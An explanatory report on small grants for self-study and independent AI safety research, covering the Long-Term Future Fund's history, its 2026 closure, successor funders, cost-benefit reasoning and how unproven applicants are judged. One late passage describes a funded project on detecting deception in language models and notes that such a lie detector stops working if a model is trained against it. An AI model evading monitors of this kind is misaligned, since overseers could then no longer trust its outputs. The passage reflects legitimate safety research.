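# Small grants for self-study and independent research in AI safety

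## What these grants are and who has given them

Small grants to individuals are one way into AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. A charitable fund pays someone directly for a few months, occasionally a year, to study the subject or try out a research project. Many recipients start with little or no track record, meaning past work others can inspect, such as papers, code, write-ups or jobs. Funders have made a number of these grants since about 2019.

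Most of these grants are for upskilling or independent research, and many are for both. An upskilling grant lets someone study, full or part time, to become able to do AI safety research. An independent-research grant is a stipend for a research project done outside any employer or university.

Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, a payout report, covered 327 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made between January 2022 and April 2023. The fund was one of the first to make small grants to individuals, and four entries from its list give an idea of the range. ("Alignment", in the table, is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. A decision transformer is a neural network that learns to choose actions, and its "circuits" are the internal parts that carry out particular computations.)

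| Recipient | Decided | Amount | Length | Stated purpose | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amrita Nair | July 2022 | $1,000 | 3 months | Learning technical AI safety, to find out whether the work suited her and perhaps make a career of it | about $330 |
| Simon Skade | August 2022 | $35,625 | 3 months | Independent study of the alignment problem, with published write-ups and a search for new insights | about $11,900 |
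| Joseph Bloom | February 2023 | $50,000 | 6 months | Research into circuits in decision transformers | about $8,300 |
| Chu Chen | November 2022 | $96,000 | 12 months | Upskilling in technical alignment research | $8,000 |

There is no standard grant. Nair and Skade were both funded for three months, but Skade received more than 35 times as much. Nair's $330 a month was probably a contribution towards her costs rather than enough to live on. Seven months later, the fund gave her another $5,000 to work on an experiment that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had proposed. Bloom's grant is the clearest case of independent research. He had already found circuits in a small decision transformer and wanted to continue that work, so he was unproven only in that he had not yet held a research job in the field.

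### Why months without income are an obstacle

People enter AI safety through PhDs, engineering jobs at safety organisations, or mentored programmes, which are fixed-length research trainings that assign each participant an experienced supervisor. The best known of these programmes, MATS (then called SERI MATS), lasted eight weeks when the fund gave it $316,000 in June 2022. Caleb Parikh, one of the fund's managers, wrote in the same payout report that when MATS began, junior researchers had very few chances to try alignment research. Many found a mentor by cold email or by meeting one at a conference. MATS generally had many more qualified applicants than places.

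Each of these routes selects people on evidence of ability, which a newcomer must first produce. Usually this means learning enough machine learning to run experiments, reading the safety literature, reproducing a published result and writing up a small project. The fund's grant descriptions cover similar work. One anonymous recipient got $65,000 for six months to work through a curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton and complete a project. Another, moving from PhD-level mathematics, got $5,300 for three months that included replicating a paper in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) records an early grant of $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis to prepare for a machine-learning PhD by writing well-known algorithms from scratch, going through textbooks and joining a safety reading group.

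All this takes long stretches of concentrated time, and usually nobody pays for it. Oliver Habryka, then a fund manager, argued for "runway" when he recommended $30,000 for Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left the research group AI Impacts. He argued that salaries in the field had been low, so researchers whose jobs did not work out had little saved and soon went into what he called emergency mode, taking whatever brought in money at the expense of research and learning. EA Funds similarly said in 2026 that applicants who cannot get funding in time may settle for a PhD, or for a secure job that does less good.

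These arguments come from people who make the grants, and they apply much more strongly to some applicants than to others. A student with free evenings or an engineer with a year's savings can do much of this work unpaid, but someone supporting a family mostly cannot.

### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2023

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 as part of EA Funds, which pools donations from people in or near effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The fund was set up to improve humanity's long-run prospects, and over the years it came to focus mostly on risks from AI.

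The fund's first grants went to established organisations. It turned to individuals in the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, under a new team of fund managers (people, often part-time, who evaluate applications and vote on them). In the November round they funded Lummis to run a small AI safety event alongside a large machine-learning conference. In the April round they distributed $875,150 in 21 grants. Three organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for Applied Rationality and Ought, received a total of $250,000. The remaining 71% went to 18 applicants under their own names, some for events or forecasting platforms, several for a few months of thinking about AI. An unexpected donation of about $715,000, which arrived after the first call for applications had closed, paid for much of the April round.

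The fund stayed small for the next two years. Asya Bergal, who joined in June 2020 and became chair in February 2021, described this period upon stepping down, in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023). Five managers handled three rounds a year, each with roughly 50 applications and $450,000. As chair, she replaced the rounds with rolling applications, which she thought gave the fund access to good grants that other funders would have missed. She also stopped requiring public reports on every grant. From January 2022 to April 2023, about 11% of the money went to grants with no public entry, so the fund's database is incomplete for that period.

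In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants totaling about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants totaling about $9.1 million. The average grant changed little (about $38,000 in 2020 and about $35,000 in the later year), so nearly all of the growth came from funding more people and projects. The share of applications that succeeded also rose, from about 16% to 30%.

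Staffing did not keep up. Managers typically worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and EA Funds had only one full-time employee, Parikh. Half of those who applied between January 2022 and April 2023 got an answer within 29 days, but some waited a very long time, and abergal took much of the blame for the delays. Slow answers are an annoyance to an organisation with reserves, but they can determine whether a person leaves a job or accepts a PhD place.

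FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had set up their own large charitable fund, collapsed in November 2022. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund went up while the total money available for such projects went down, and at least one manager was overwhelmingly busy with the aftermath. At the end of the year the managers raised their funding bar, the average score an application must reach. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022. In early July 2023 the fund held just under $1 million, about what it had been spending each month that spring, and it had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that cleared the bar. Whether a good application got money now depended partly on the month it arrived.

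The fund was also trying to become more independent of Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, which had supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. As a transitional measure, Open Philanthropy matched small donors two to one, up to $3.5 million.

### Closure in 2026

In early 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund tried returning to grant rounds, partly to reset its funding bar and partly to give applicants a date for a decision. People who applied by 15 February were due to get a decision by the end of March and, in most cases, money by the end of April. The fund still listed "promising individuals seeking career transitions" among those it frequently funded.

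EA Funds announced on 11 August 2026 that it was closing the fund (the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* page gives the date and links to the announcement). Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. That total includes grants to organisations and grants for workshops and work on pandemics and other subjects, so unproven individuals in AI safety received less.

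Parikh, who by then led the fund, explained the closure in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), speaking for himself and noting that other managers might disagree. Few others made grants in AI safety when the fund began, but several grantmakers now run large programmes, including ones for people changing career. He doubted that the field most needed more hours spent evaluating applications, and he thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop deep views of one's own about the work. He and his colleagues also had other projects they considered more valuable.

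His remaining reason was legal and administrative friction. The fund's parent body, the Centre for Effective Altruism, could handle most grants comfortably, but a meaningful share of those that excited Parikh most were legally complex, such as grants to individuals. These took a disproportionate amount of staff time and risk, and he found himself adjusting which grants he would consider to suit the Centre. He said this was a reasonable trade for the Centre to make, but he did not want to make it himself. EA Funds says it is working on smoother procedures.

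Parikh also explained why EA Funds did not give the fund's name to a new team. He thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that newcomers should earn their own reputation. Giving What We Can, which assesses funds on behalf of donors, similarly will not apply its evaluation of the old fund to the successor, and plans to evaluate the successor separately in early 2027 (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*).

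About $3.7 million remained. The departing managers kept control of three-quarters of it, about $2.8 million, to spend mainly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons, with some going to existing applications. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to start the successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

### Who funds unproven people as of late 2026

The Transformative AI Fund is the closest replacement. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, heads it full time. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, individuals can apply at any time, and grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. The fund can support training for researchers. Three of the four grants in the table above would fit the usual range, while Nair's $1,000 would be well below it. The fund's founders are more interested in starting new organisations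 than in adding to the courses and fellowships that develop people, so someone who wants only to study may find it harder to get a grant than under the old fund. How the fund treats such applicants in practice is still unclear. EA Funds promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026, including figures on response times, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

Lightcone Commons belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, and has no single pot of money. Its founder describes the procedure in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026). Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them. Funders then either rank projects themselves or list the evaluators whose judgement they want to follow. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving away. For example, if one brings $3 million to the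 round and another brings $1 million, they pay $30,000 and $10,000 towards a $40,000 stipend that both want to fund. The plan is to hold a round every three months, with a deadline two months before the recommendations.

Habryka expected funders to give out $15 million to $25 million in the first round. The Long-Term Future Fund was to contribute about $2 million of this, alongside larger donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had settled the first round's grants. Individuals can apply from almost anywhere, although sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible, according to the platform. The application form has four required sections, and applicants can edit it after submitting. Through a faster channel, a funder can give a trusted person a budget to spend without waiting for the round. Habryka hopes that most successful applicants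 will eventually get at least part of their money this way within one or two weeks. This speed may be the platform's most important feature for applicants with rent to pay, but he expected such grants to be limited at first.

Some of the old fund's managers plan to continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which was to put about $2 million of its own money into the first Lightcone round. Coefficient Giving has also paid for career transitions. BlueDot Impact, which teaches introductory courses on AI safety, has made small grants to people moving into the field.

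Manifund gives budgets to individual experts, called regrantors, who each decide what to support, so an applicant has to convince one person rather than a committee. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. But some recipients are established groups, and the largest grants are well over $100,000.

Two more sources are open to individuals, but with narrower terms or a lower chance of success. The Foresight Institute offers money, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Its call *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which closed on 31 October 2026, gave priority to AI-centred projects whose members wanted to work there in person, which suits a research project better than studying at home. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a grants programme that takes proposals on any subject.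 Its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists 42 successes out of 654 applications, about one in sixteen.

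## Working out whether a small grant is worth its cost

A small grant to an unproven person is a bet with a known stake and an uncertain return. Its expected net value is:

(V × Δp) − S − E − F

V is the value of a success, such as one more capable AI safety researcher. Δp is how much the grant raises the probability of success. S is the stipend, E is the cost of the evaluators' time, and F is the value of the work the recipient gives up during the grant.

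Δp is the easiest term to get wrong because it depends on an applicant's chances without the grant as well as with it. Suppose one applicant has a 60% chance of becoming a researcher with the grant and a 55% chance without it, while another has a 20% chance with it and a 5% chance without it. The grant adds 15 percentage points for the second applicant and only 5 for the first, even though the first is more likely to become a researcher.

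The same problem affects a whole portfolio. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023) gives the fund's mean grant in the year to March 2023 as $34,600, so 100 grants of that size cost $3.46 million. The other figures in this example are assumed. If 30 of the 100 recipients go on to work in AI safety, the cost is about $115,000 per entrant. But some of the 30 would have entered the field anyway, and the funder should count only the others. The last column adds $2,000 per grant for evaluation and $10,000 for forgone work.

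| Would have entered anyway | Additional entrants | Δp | Stipends per additional entrant | All costs per additional entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30% | $115,000 | $155,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 20% | $173,000 | $233,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 10% | $346,000 | $466,000 |

The grants break even on average when V, the value of an extra researcher, equals the cost per additional entrant. If V is lower, they lose value on average. A funder who knows only that 30 former recipients work in the field cannot tell which row applies.

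The value of the work a grantee gives up is hard to estimate. A student who would otherwise have spent the summer working in a shop gives up little that matters to AI safety, while an engineer who leaves a safety organisation to study may give up a lot.

### What one more researcher is worth

Few people have tried to estimate V. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), someone asked how much extra money in 2028 would be worth as much to the field as one more full-time safety researcher starting immediately. Lauro Langosco, a guest manager at the fund, gave a "wild guess" of $500,000 to $10 million as a 90% interval.

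Daniel Eth, another guest manager, based his estimate on costs. He assumed that the least promising alignment researcher still worth funding costs about $100,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10% a year, paying that forever is equivalent to paying $1 million today, or about $1.6 million in 2028. He therefore valued such a person at $1 million to $2 million in 2028 money. He thought a decent number of people might be worth ten times as much, and that people worth a hundred times as much would be rare.

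If V is $1 million, even the bottom row of the table looks like a bargain. But Eth assumed that the researcher works forever, while noting that AI might force people into retirement. Five years of the same work would be worth only about $380,000, barely more than the $346,000 in stipends. He also assumed that AI would not have changed the value of money in strange ways by 2028, for example by letting people buy research labour directly. That assumption looks much weaker in late 2026 than it did in 2023.

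The other reason is that somebody has to keep paying the researcher after the grant ends. A researcher whose work is worth $1 million and who costs $1 million to employ adds nothing on balance. Eth acknowledged this, though he thought very few people would be that close to breaking even. V should therefore be net of later salaries. Most of the case for these grants then depends on recipients who turn out to be much better than the least promising researcher worth employing.

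### Hits-based giving

A funder who practices hits-based giving accepts that most grants will achieve little, expecting a few large successes to make up for the rest. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so a funder who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between them.

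The argument is stronger when successes vary widely in value, as Eth thought they did among researchers. Someone whose work is worth $10 million and who costs $1 million to employ has a net value of $9 million, enough to pay for 260 average stipends. The funder could therefore break even on stipends if one grant in 260 (about 0.4%) brought in such a person who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, even if all the other recipients returned to their old careers.

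Coefficient Giving also cites the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which is credited with saving about a billion people from starvation. Cases like this show that philanthropic hits happen, but they are weak evidence of how often, because nobody compiles a similar list of bold grants that failed.

The approach also gives less reason to fund beginners than it might seem to. Coefficient Giving looks for people with strong track records and reports that past performance predicts future results. It is more willing to back an unproven idea than an unproven person. It also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants.

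### Telling a good portfolio from a bad one

If a funder expects most grants to fail, a failed grant is weak evidence that the funder chose badly. *Review of Past Grants*, a forum post from June 2024, shows how this frustrates donors. In July 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund approved $100,000 for a company to make a video game about the difficulty of designing an AI that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, the post's author could find no evidence of the game. The author also complained about career changers who needed a lot of money and independent researchers who had published no papers.

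Habryka, the grant's main evaluator, replied that it was bad in retrospect and that he probably would not make it again, but that most early-stage ventures end this way. He may well be right, but if so, careful and careless funders will both have made many grants that came to nothing.

Even a large difference between two funders can be hard to see after 100 grants. Suppose that one funder averages one hit, meaning a $9 million person, in every 100 grants, and another averages one in every 500. The first gets back about 2.6 times what it spends on stipends, and the second about half. After 100 grants each, there is a 37% chance that the better funder has had no hits and an 18% chance that the worse one has had at least one. Over 820 grants, roughly the number the Long-Term Future Fund made in its lifetime, the better funder would expect about eight hits and the worse one fewer than two. That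 difference is clearer, but it takes years to appear, and people would still have to agree on what counts as a hit.

In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 for someone to study the question. In 2024, a commenter on *Review of Past Grants* was still asking for a proper evaluation, and suggested that funds spend about 2% of their grant money on an outside reviewer. The commenter also wanted funders to label their hits-based grants in advance, so that nobody could pick out the successes afterwards.

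A funder can be judged on its forecasts long before it has had enough big successes to count. Coefficient Giving says that its staff estimate a grant's odds of success and track those forecasts over time, and that it does not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. A fund for individuals could do the same with earlier results, such as whether the person finishes the project or finds a research job within two years, so that every grant provides evidence. If the fund estimates that each of 100 people has a 30% chance of getting a research job and only five get one, its judgement was poor, even if one of the five turns out to be brilliant.

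This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Even if the fund can predict who will get a job, it may not be able to spot exceptional researchers, and the financial case may depend on finding them. The Long-Term Future Fund's scores would not have helped much with this either. Its managers generally scored applications to judge whether they would clear the bar for funding, not to track expected cost-effectiveness, and they scored less precisely when the answer was obvious.

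EA Funds also expects most of the Transformative AI Fund's grants to yield little or nothing, and it asks people to judge the new fund by its quarterly reports. Those reports will help with this problem only if they compare results with earlier predictions.

### Three sources of value

Grantmakers mention at least three things that can make a small grant worthwhile: the work it funds, the recipient's later career and what the funder learns.

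Sometimes the work itself is enough to justify a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund invented some representative grants to show donors, including $2,500 for a researcher with legal expertise to spend two weeks on a paper about antitrust law and AI safety. A funder can judge that grant by the paper. Another invented example, a four-month stipend of $7,500 to help a physics PhD student move into AI safety, makes sense mainly as a bet on the student's career. Eth thought that for many recipients close to the funding bar, most of the expected benefit came from the chance that they would prove "surprisingly good" at alignment research. So a grant can be good even if the first project is mediocre. But if the project has little value and the person leaves the field, only the third source is left.

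The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, whose managers overlap with the old fund's, includes that third source, information, among its published criteria. Its *Our grantmaking process* gives the example of Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. The ARM Fund's team first funded him, through the Long-Term Future Fund, when other funders doubted the value of communicating technical ideas outside papers and dense blog posts. The team wanted the videos, and also wanted to find out whether the approach could work. It now considers this one of its better grants and has continued to fund him.

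Information from a grant is valuable only if it can change a later decision, so somebody has to look at the results. One grant to Miles tested a kind of project that few others had tried. From the fiftieth stipend for studying machine learning, a funder learns little about such stipends in general, but may learn whether the recipient deserves a second, larger grant.

The ARM Fund's other criteria cover most of the remaining terms in the calculation. The fund prefers applicants who have done valuable work before, but is "very open" to people new to AI safety who show other signs of promise. It also asks applicants to explain concretely how their work would reduce risk and what more they could achieve with additional money.

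The ARM Fund's criteria also include harm, which the simple formula leaves out. The worst result for a venture capitalist is usually losing the investment, but a bad grant can leave the world worse off. The fund worries most about work that speeds up AI progress, and also about work that makes dangerous AI look safe. Upskilling grants carry a version of the first risk, because recipients can use the machine learning skills they gain to make AI systems more powerful. A full calculation would subtract the probability of each harm multiplied by the damage it would do.

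### How often managers do the calculation

Fund managers rarely write down these estimates for individual applications. In 2023, a Long-Term Future Fund manager guessed that he and his colleagues made explicit estimates for 5 to 20% of grants. They often saw similar applications, so they did not need to repeat the calculation each time. Another manager had made estimates for whole classes of grant, such as those to independent researchers, and then applied rough rules to individual cases.

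A third grantmaker usually compared grants directly. He took a grant that was only just worth making and asked how many of those the new request would displace. If the borderline grant cost $35,000 and an applicant wanted $70,000, he would ask whether funding this one person looked better than making two borderline grants.

The funding bar then serves as a rough threshold for whether a grant is worth its cost. On the Long-Term Future Fund's scale from −5 to +5, the bar was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by August 2023. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager, described a common kind of applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who is interested in the field and shows above-average competence, but who has nothing exceptional to show and whose proposal does not excite the managers. He thought a typical application of this kind would be just above the 2.0 bar and a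 bit below the 2.5 bar.

### The cost of evaluation

Evaluation costs money too, and much of the cost does not depend on the size of the grant. Habryka said in September 2023 that the Long-Term Future Fund made about 250 grants a year with around 1.5 full-time staff. At 2,000 working hours a year each, that is about 12 hours per grant made, including time spent on rejected applications. Assuming an hour costs $100, evaluation adds $1,200 per grant, which is about 3.5% of an average grant of $34,600 but 24% of a $5,000 grant.

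An earlier estimate is higher. In the discussion of an EA Funds update announced in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Funds* (2019), a staff member put administration at roughly $750 per grant. He guessed that each fund manager's time was worth another $500 to $1,000 per recommendation, or $2,000 to $4,000 for a team of four. The total is $2,750 to $4,750, which could nearly double the cost of a $5,000 grant. By 2023, one manager evaluated most applications and the chair did a quick check. On the same assumptions, counting only that manager's time, the total falls to between $1,250 and $1,750.

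Applicants the grantmaker doesn't know take longer to evaluate. Habryka estimated in 2019 that if he had only the application to go on, he needed at least five and often ten extra hours for interviews and references. The fund had a $10,000 minimum at the time and turned some people down for asking for less. It justified the minimum partly by overhead, which he put at about $2,000 per grant. Critics pointed out that a minimum encourages people to ask for more than they need, and that a $5,000 grant could easily be worth making despite $2,000 of overhead.

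Evaluators' wages may also understate the cost of evaluating a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time on work like their grantees', so evaluating grants could take time away from safety research. According to EA Funds, Lightcone Commons normally charges a 3% platform fee and a 2% evaluator fee. Together these come to $250 on a $5,000 grant, much less than any of these estimates, so fees on larger grants probably have to cover part of the cost of evaluating smaller ones.

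A funder with a fixed budget who spends $1,200 evaluating each $5,000 grant can make about a fifth fewer grants. To make up for that, the evaluation has to raise the success rate by 24% compared with a much cheaper check, for example from 10% to 12.4%. On a $34,600 grant, a rise from 10% to about 10.35% is enough. It therefore makes sense to decide small requests quickly unless the evaluator sees a risk of real harm. In that case, a few more hours of evaluation could prevent a loss much larger than the stipend.

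## Judging applicants who have little to show

The Long-Term Future Fund assigned each application to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who weighed the likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and gave it a score from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact. Other managers could also score it, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed its funding bar. The ARM Fund describes almost the same procedure, with a bar somewhere between 2.5 and 3. Its managers can read the investigator's written assessment before they score, so their scores may partly reflect the investigator's opinion. Other reviewers then check approved grants for problems outside the managers' expertise, mainly in charity law, and almost all pass.

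By 2023, most applications had only one evaluator and a quick check by the chair, so an applicant's chances depended a good deal on who happened to read the form.

When several managers did score, the average favoured applicants whom everyone quite liked. Three scores of 2.6 clear a bar of 2.5, while a 5 and two 1s average 2.33 and fall short. A hits-based funder might prefer the second applicant. The managers allowed for this by leaning towards approval when one of them was very excited and the others were neutral. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people new to AI safety. The investigator strongly supported it and two other managers who examined it closely doubted that it met the bar, but it passed the vote. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) took questions from the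 public, one manager had suggested testing this policy by looking again at past grants on which the scores had differed widely.

### A moving bar

After rising from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and to 2.9 by August 2023, the bar peaked around September 2023. By mid-2024 it was back at roughly its early 2023 level. An application that averaged 2.3 would have succeeded in October 2022 and failed in December. (Desk rejections, in the table, are applications that managers turned down without a full evaluation.)

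| Period | Funding bar | Accepted, leaving out desk rejections | Accepted, counting desk rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 2.0, then 2.5 | 50.0% | 37.4% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 2.5, then 2.9 or higher, then falling | 23.7% | 19.3% |

The managers desk-rejected about a quarter of applications in the first period and just under a fifth in the second, so the acceptance rate fell because they turned down far more of the applications they evaluated in full. The bar set at the end of 2022 explains only part of this. Assuming that managers scored consistently, removing the 28% of earlier 2022 grants that it would have excluded cuts an acceptance rate of 50% to 36%, still well above 23.7%. The bar's second rise, to 2.9, probably explains much of the rest.

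### What can stand in for a track record

The fund wanted evidence that applicants had the skills for the work or study they planned. According to Bergal and colleagues, the evidence could be experience, credentials or "a particularly remarkable application". People who wanted help with their careers also had to show a strong interest in a field such as AI safety. Interest is less useful for telling strong applicants from weak ones because it is much easier to show than skill. A few months in a reading group is enough.

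A finished piece of work, even a small one, is usually the best evidence, because a manager can read it without relying on anyone's opinion. Matthew Gray, a guest manager, recommended $195,000 for Jessica Rumbelow to start an interpretability organisation. His main reason was her research with Matthew Watkins at MATS, where they discovered fragments of text that language models handle abnormally.

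A fund manager can recommend a grant without liking the research direction. In 2019 Habryka recommended one to Alexander Turner, then a third-year PhD student, although he doubted that Turner's topic (how to measure and limit an AI's impact on its surroundings) would lead to much. He admired how Turner went about the work, and he relied on the judgment of other researchers who thought better of the topic. Turner kept finding more than Habryka had expected. Four years later, according to Bergal and colleagues, Habryka was still unexcited by most of Turner's directions but considered the grants to him among the fund's best in recent years.

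References matter most when there is little work to read or the manager cannot judge it. Habryka said publicly in 2020 that he and his colleagues had wide networks and could quickly collect good references on people whose projects had no record yet. A reference is most useful when the referee has watched the applicant work and can compare them with others who have done the same thing. General praise is less useful because applicants usually pick referees who like them.

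Some applicants have shown persistence elsewhere. In its December 2021 recommendations, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Peter Hartree $60,000 for independent study and a few special projects. He had worked for several years at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, had very strong references and had built things of his own, including an email tool called Inbox When Ready. That history is good evidence for a study grant in particular, because a person on one has no manager and few deadlines, and Hartree had already finished projects under those conditions.

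Skill from another field is weaker evidence, but it is often all a career changer has. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* lists people it would consider, such as a recent physics PhD who wants six months for machine learning and interpretability projects, or a senior engineer leaving an AI company to explore safety work. A doctorate in physics shows that someone can learn hard technical material and stay with a problem for years. It is much weaker evidence that they will pick useful problems in AI safety, where people disagree about which problems are useful.

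A manager can also accept thin evidence if the grant is small. The fund gave Joshua Clymer, who had previously worked on field-building and communications, $1,500 to rent computing power for his first technical safety project. The project was to test whether models that learn to follow instructions on some tasks also follow them on very different ones. The managers liked the grant because it was cheap and tractable. Habryka felt less confident about a $10,000 grant to Orpheus Lummis in 2019 than about any other he recommended in that round, but it was the smallest and seemed unlikely to do much harm, so he was comfortable checking less.

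Funders open to beginners in late 2026 ask for different things. Coefficient Giving asks for a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a budget, a CV and academic transcripts, and sometimes holds a short interview. With so little text, the CV and transcripts probably count for a lot. For its *Career Transition Grants*, which start at about $20,000, BlueDot puts more weight on what applicants have done recently. It asks for work samples, or for "strong analogous work" from people who have none in AI safety. It may then ask a follow-up question, consult an expert or contact a referee, and it interviews selected applicants about whatever is still in doubt. BlueDot has made 84 of these grants, worth $5.3 million in total.

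Interviews are more useful now than in 2023. AI can do much of the coding and writing behind a replication or a small project, so a polished sample is weaker evidence of what the applicant can do. A funder can learn more by asking why they chose one experiment over another, or what they would do if a result failed to hold up.

### Two decisions by Thomas Larsen

Larsen, a guest manager, published his reasoning for two six-month grants to people without an established record in AI safety research. Joseph Bloom received $50,000 to continue his work on decision transformers. The other grant was $167,480, or about $42,000 each, for a team of four from MATS: Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklamanos.

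Bloom's main evidence was the circuits he had already found in a decision transformer that acted in a simple simulated environment. His write-up was good enough to change some of Larsen's views about what such models learn. Larsen particularly liked that Bloom had found directions in the model's internal representations that corresponded to its preferences. He thought this might be a first step towards "retargeting the search", which means finding the part of an AI that searches for ways to reach a goal and pointing it at a goal that people choose. He added that this would first require a much better understanding of the circuits that do the searching.

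This was good evidence that Bloom could get experiments to work and explain them without a research job. It was weaker evidence that Bloom could handle harder problems, since a small model in a simple environment is much easier to analyze than a large one.

A referee also told Larsen that Bloom had been among the top three participants in ARENA, an intensive course in the engineering skills that safety research requires, and that he was very motivated and took initiative. Participants do much the same exercises, so the ranking compares their technical skill fairly directly. Because the course sets those exercises, the ranking doesn't show whether someone can choose their own work, as an independent researcher must. Bloom's transformer project gave evidence that he could. His motivation mattered because he would be working alone, but Larsen had only the referee's opinion of it.

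Larsen expected that without the grant, Bloom would look for other funding and, if that failed, for a job as a research engineer at a safety organisation. He thought such a job would generally be more productive than independent research and encouraged Bloom to apply. But the jobs were so competitive that Bloom would probably not get one, and in that case Larsen thought it would be great to pay him to work independently.

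The better the evidence for an applicant, the more likely it is that an employer or another funder will also want them, and the less the grant adds. Larsen's answer depends on there being many more good applicants than jobs, which was plausible in early 2023. It also depends on the subject. By mid-2024, the managers had become somewhat stricter about this kind of interpretability, partly because money and jobs for it had become easier to find elsewhere, so an identical application would have been less likely to be funded.

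For the team of four, Larsen asked whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely this team was to succeed. The project built on *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a paper by Collin Burns and colleagues, which searches a language model's internal activity for a pattern that tracks whether a statement is true. The method relies on the logical rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. The team wanted to use two statements at a time, which gives more rules (for example, "p and q" can never be more probable than p alone). They also wanted to connect the method with other work on how models compute.

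Larsen was lukewarm about the project and expected it to lead to slightly better monitoring at best. He thought such a lie detector would stop working if developers trained a model against it, so they could use it to spot a deceptive model but not to fix it. Spotting one could still be useful, because it might persuade people to stop before building something more dangerous.

His opinion of the team was better, though the evidence was mixed:

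- During MATS they had produced reasonable work, including the beginning of a replication of the Burns paper. This showed that they could run the method, but a partial replication is weak evidence that someone can improve on the original.
- Their application was short on specifics, so Larsen took their ideas from a post they had written. He thought the ideas were reasonable things to try and expected most of the benefit to come from experimenting and adjusting.
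- They had published several papers between them, but none had an established research record. Larsen counted this as a reservation.
- Burns and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had mentored at MATS, gave strong references, which made Larsen "a lot more excited".

The references seem to have made a big difference. Burns was unusually well placed to judge whether the four understood his method. He also had some reason to welcome people who wanted to extend it, so his support was better evidence of their competence than of the project's importance. Larsen seems to have treated it that way, since he still doubted the project and funded the team partly to see how they would do.

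### The typical borderline applicant

Most applicants had less to show than Bloom. Linchuan Zhang described the common borderline case as a student or recent graduate with nothing exceptional to show, and gave some typical requests. One applicant wants a stipend of 6 to 12 months for a project that excites their mentor, a fairly prominent researcher, but not the managers or their advisers. Another wants to take an introductory course in AI safety. A third wants time to read and think about which global risks are most pressing before choosing a career.

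The mentor's support is not enough in the first case, but references helped Hänni's team a great deal, probably because Larsen could also see the work of the people being vouched for. A mentor who likes a project has often helped to shape it, so a manager learns less about the student from the mentor's enthusiasm.

Zhang said that he would look more favourably on an applicant who showed more dedication, more of a track record in a relevant area or exceptional talent. Evidence of deceit, harmful unilateral behaviour and rumours of misconduct too minor for a formal investigation would count against them. The favourable signs mostly concern ability and the unfavourable ones mostly concern character, and someone with no history has little evidence of either kind. Their score therefore stays near the middle, between the old bar of 2.0 and the later one of 2.5, so they would have cleared the bar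 before it rose at the end of 2022 but not afterwards.

The Long-Term Future Fund advised applicants against copying the projects it ranked highest, because it thought success depended heavily on the fit between the person and the project. Applicants with little to show therefore could not help their case much by choosing a more fashionable topic.

### Whether near-misses came to have more of a record

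The fund published three lists of invented cases to show donors what extra money would buy. Managers wrote them by altering and blending real applications. The August 2023 list groups the cases by how much money the fund would need to reach them, and the 2.9 bar falls between two of the groups. The November 2023 list has ten cases that the fund narrowly rejected. The Long-Term Future Fund list from November 2024 has nine that it narrowly accepted or rejected, without identifying which.

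| List | Cases near the bar | Applicant has published papers | Mainly for learning or a change of career, outside a PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
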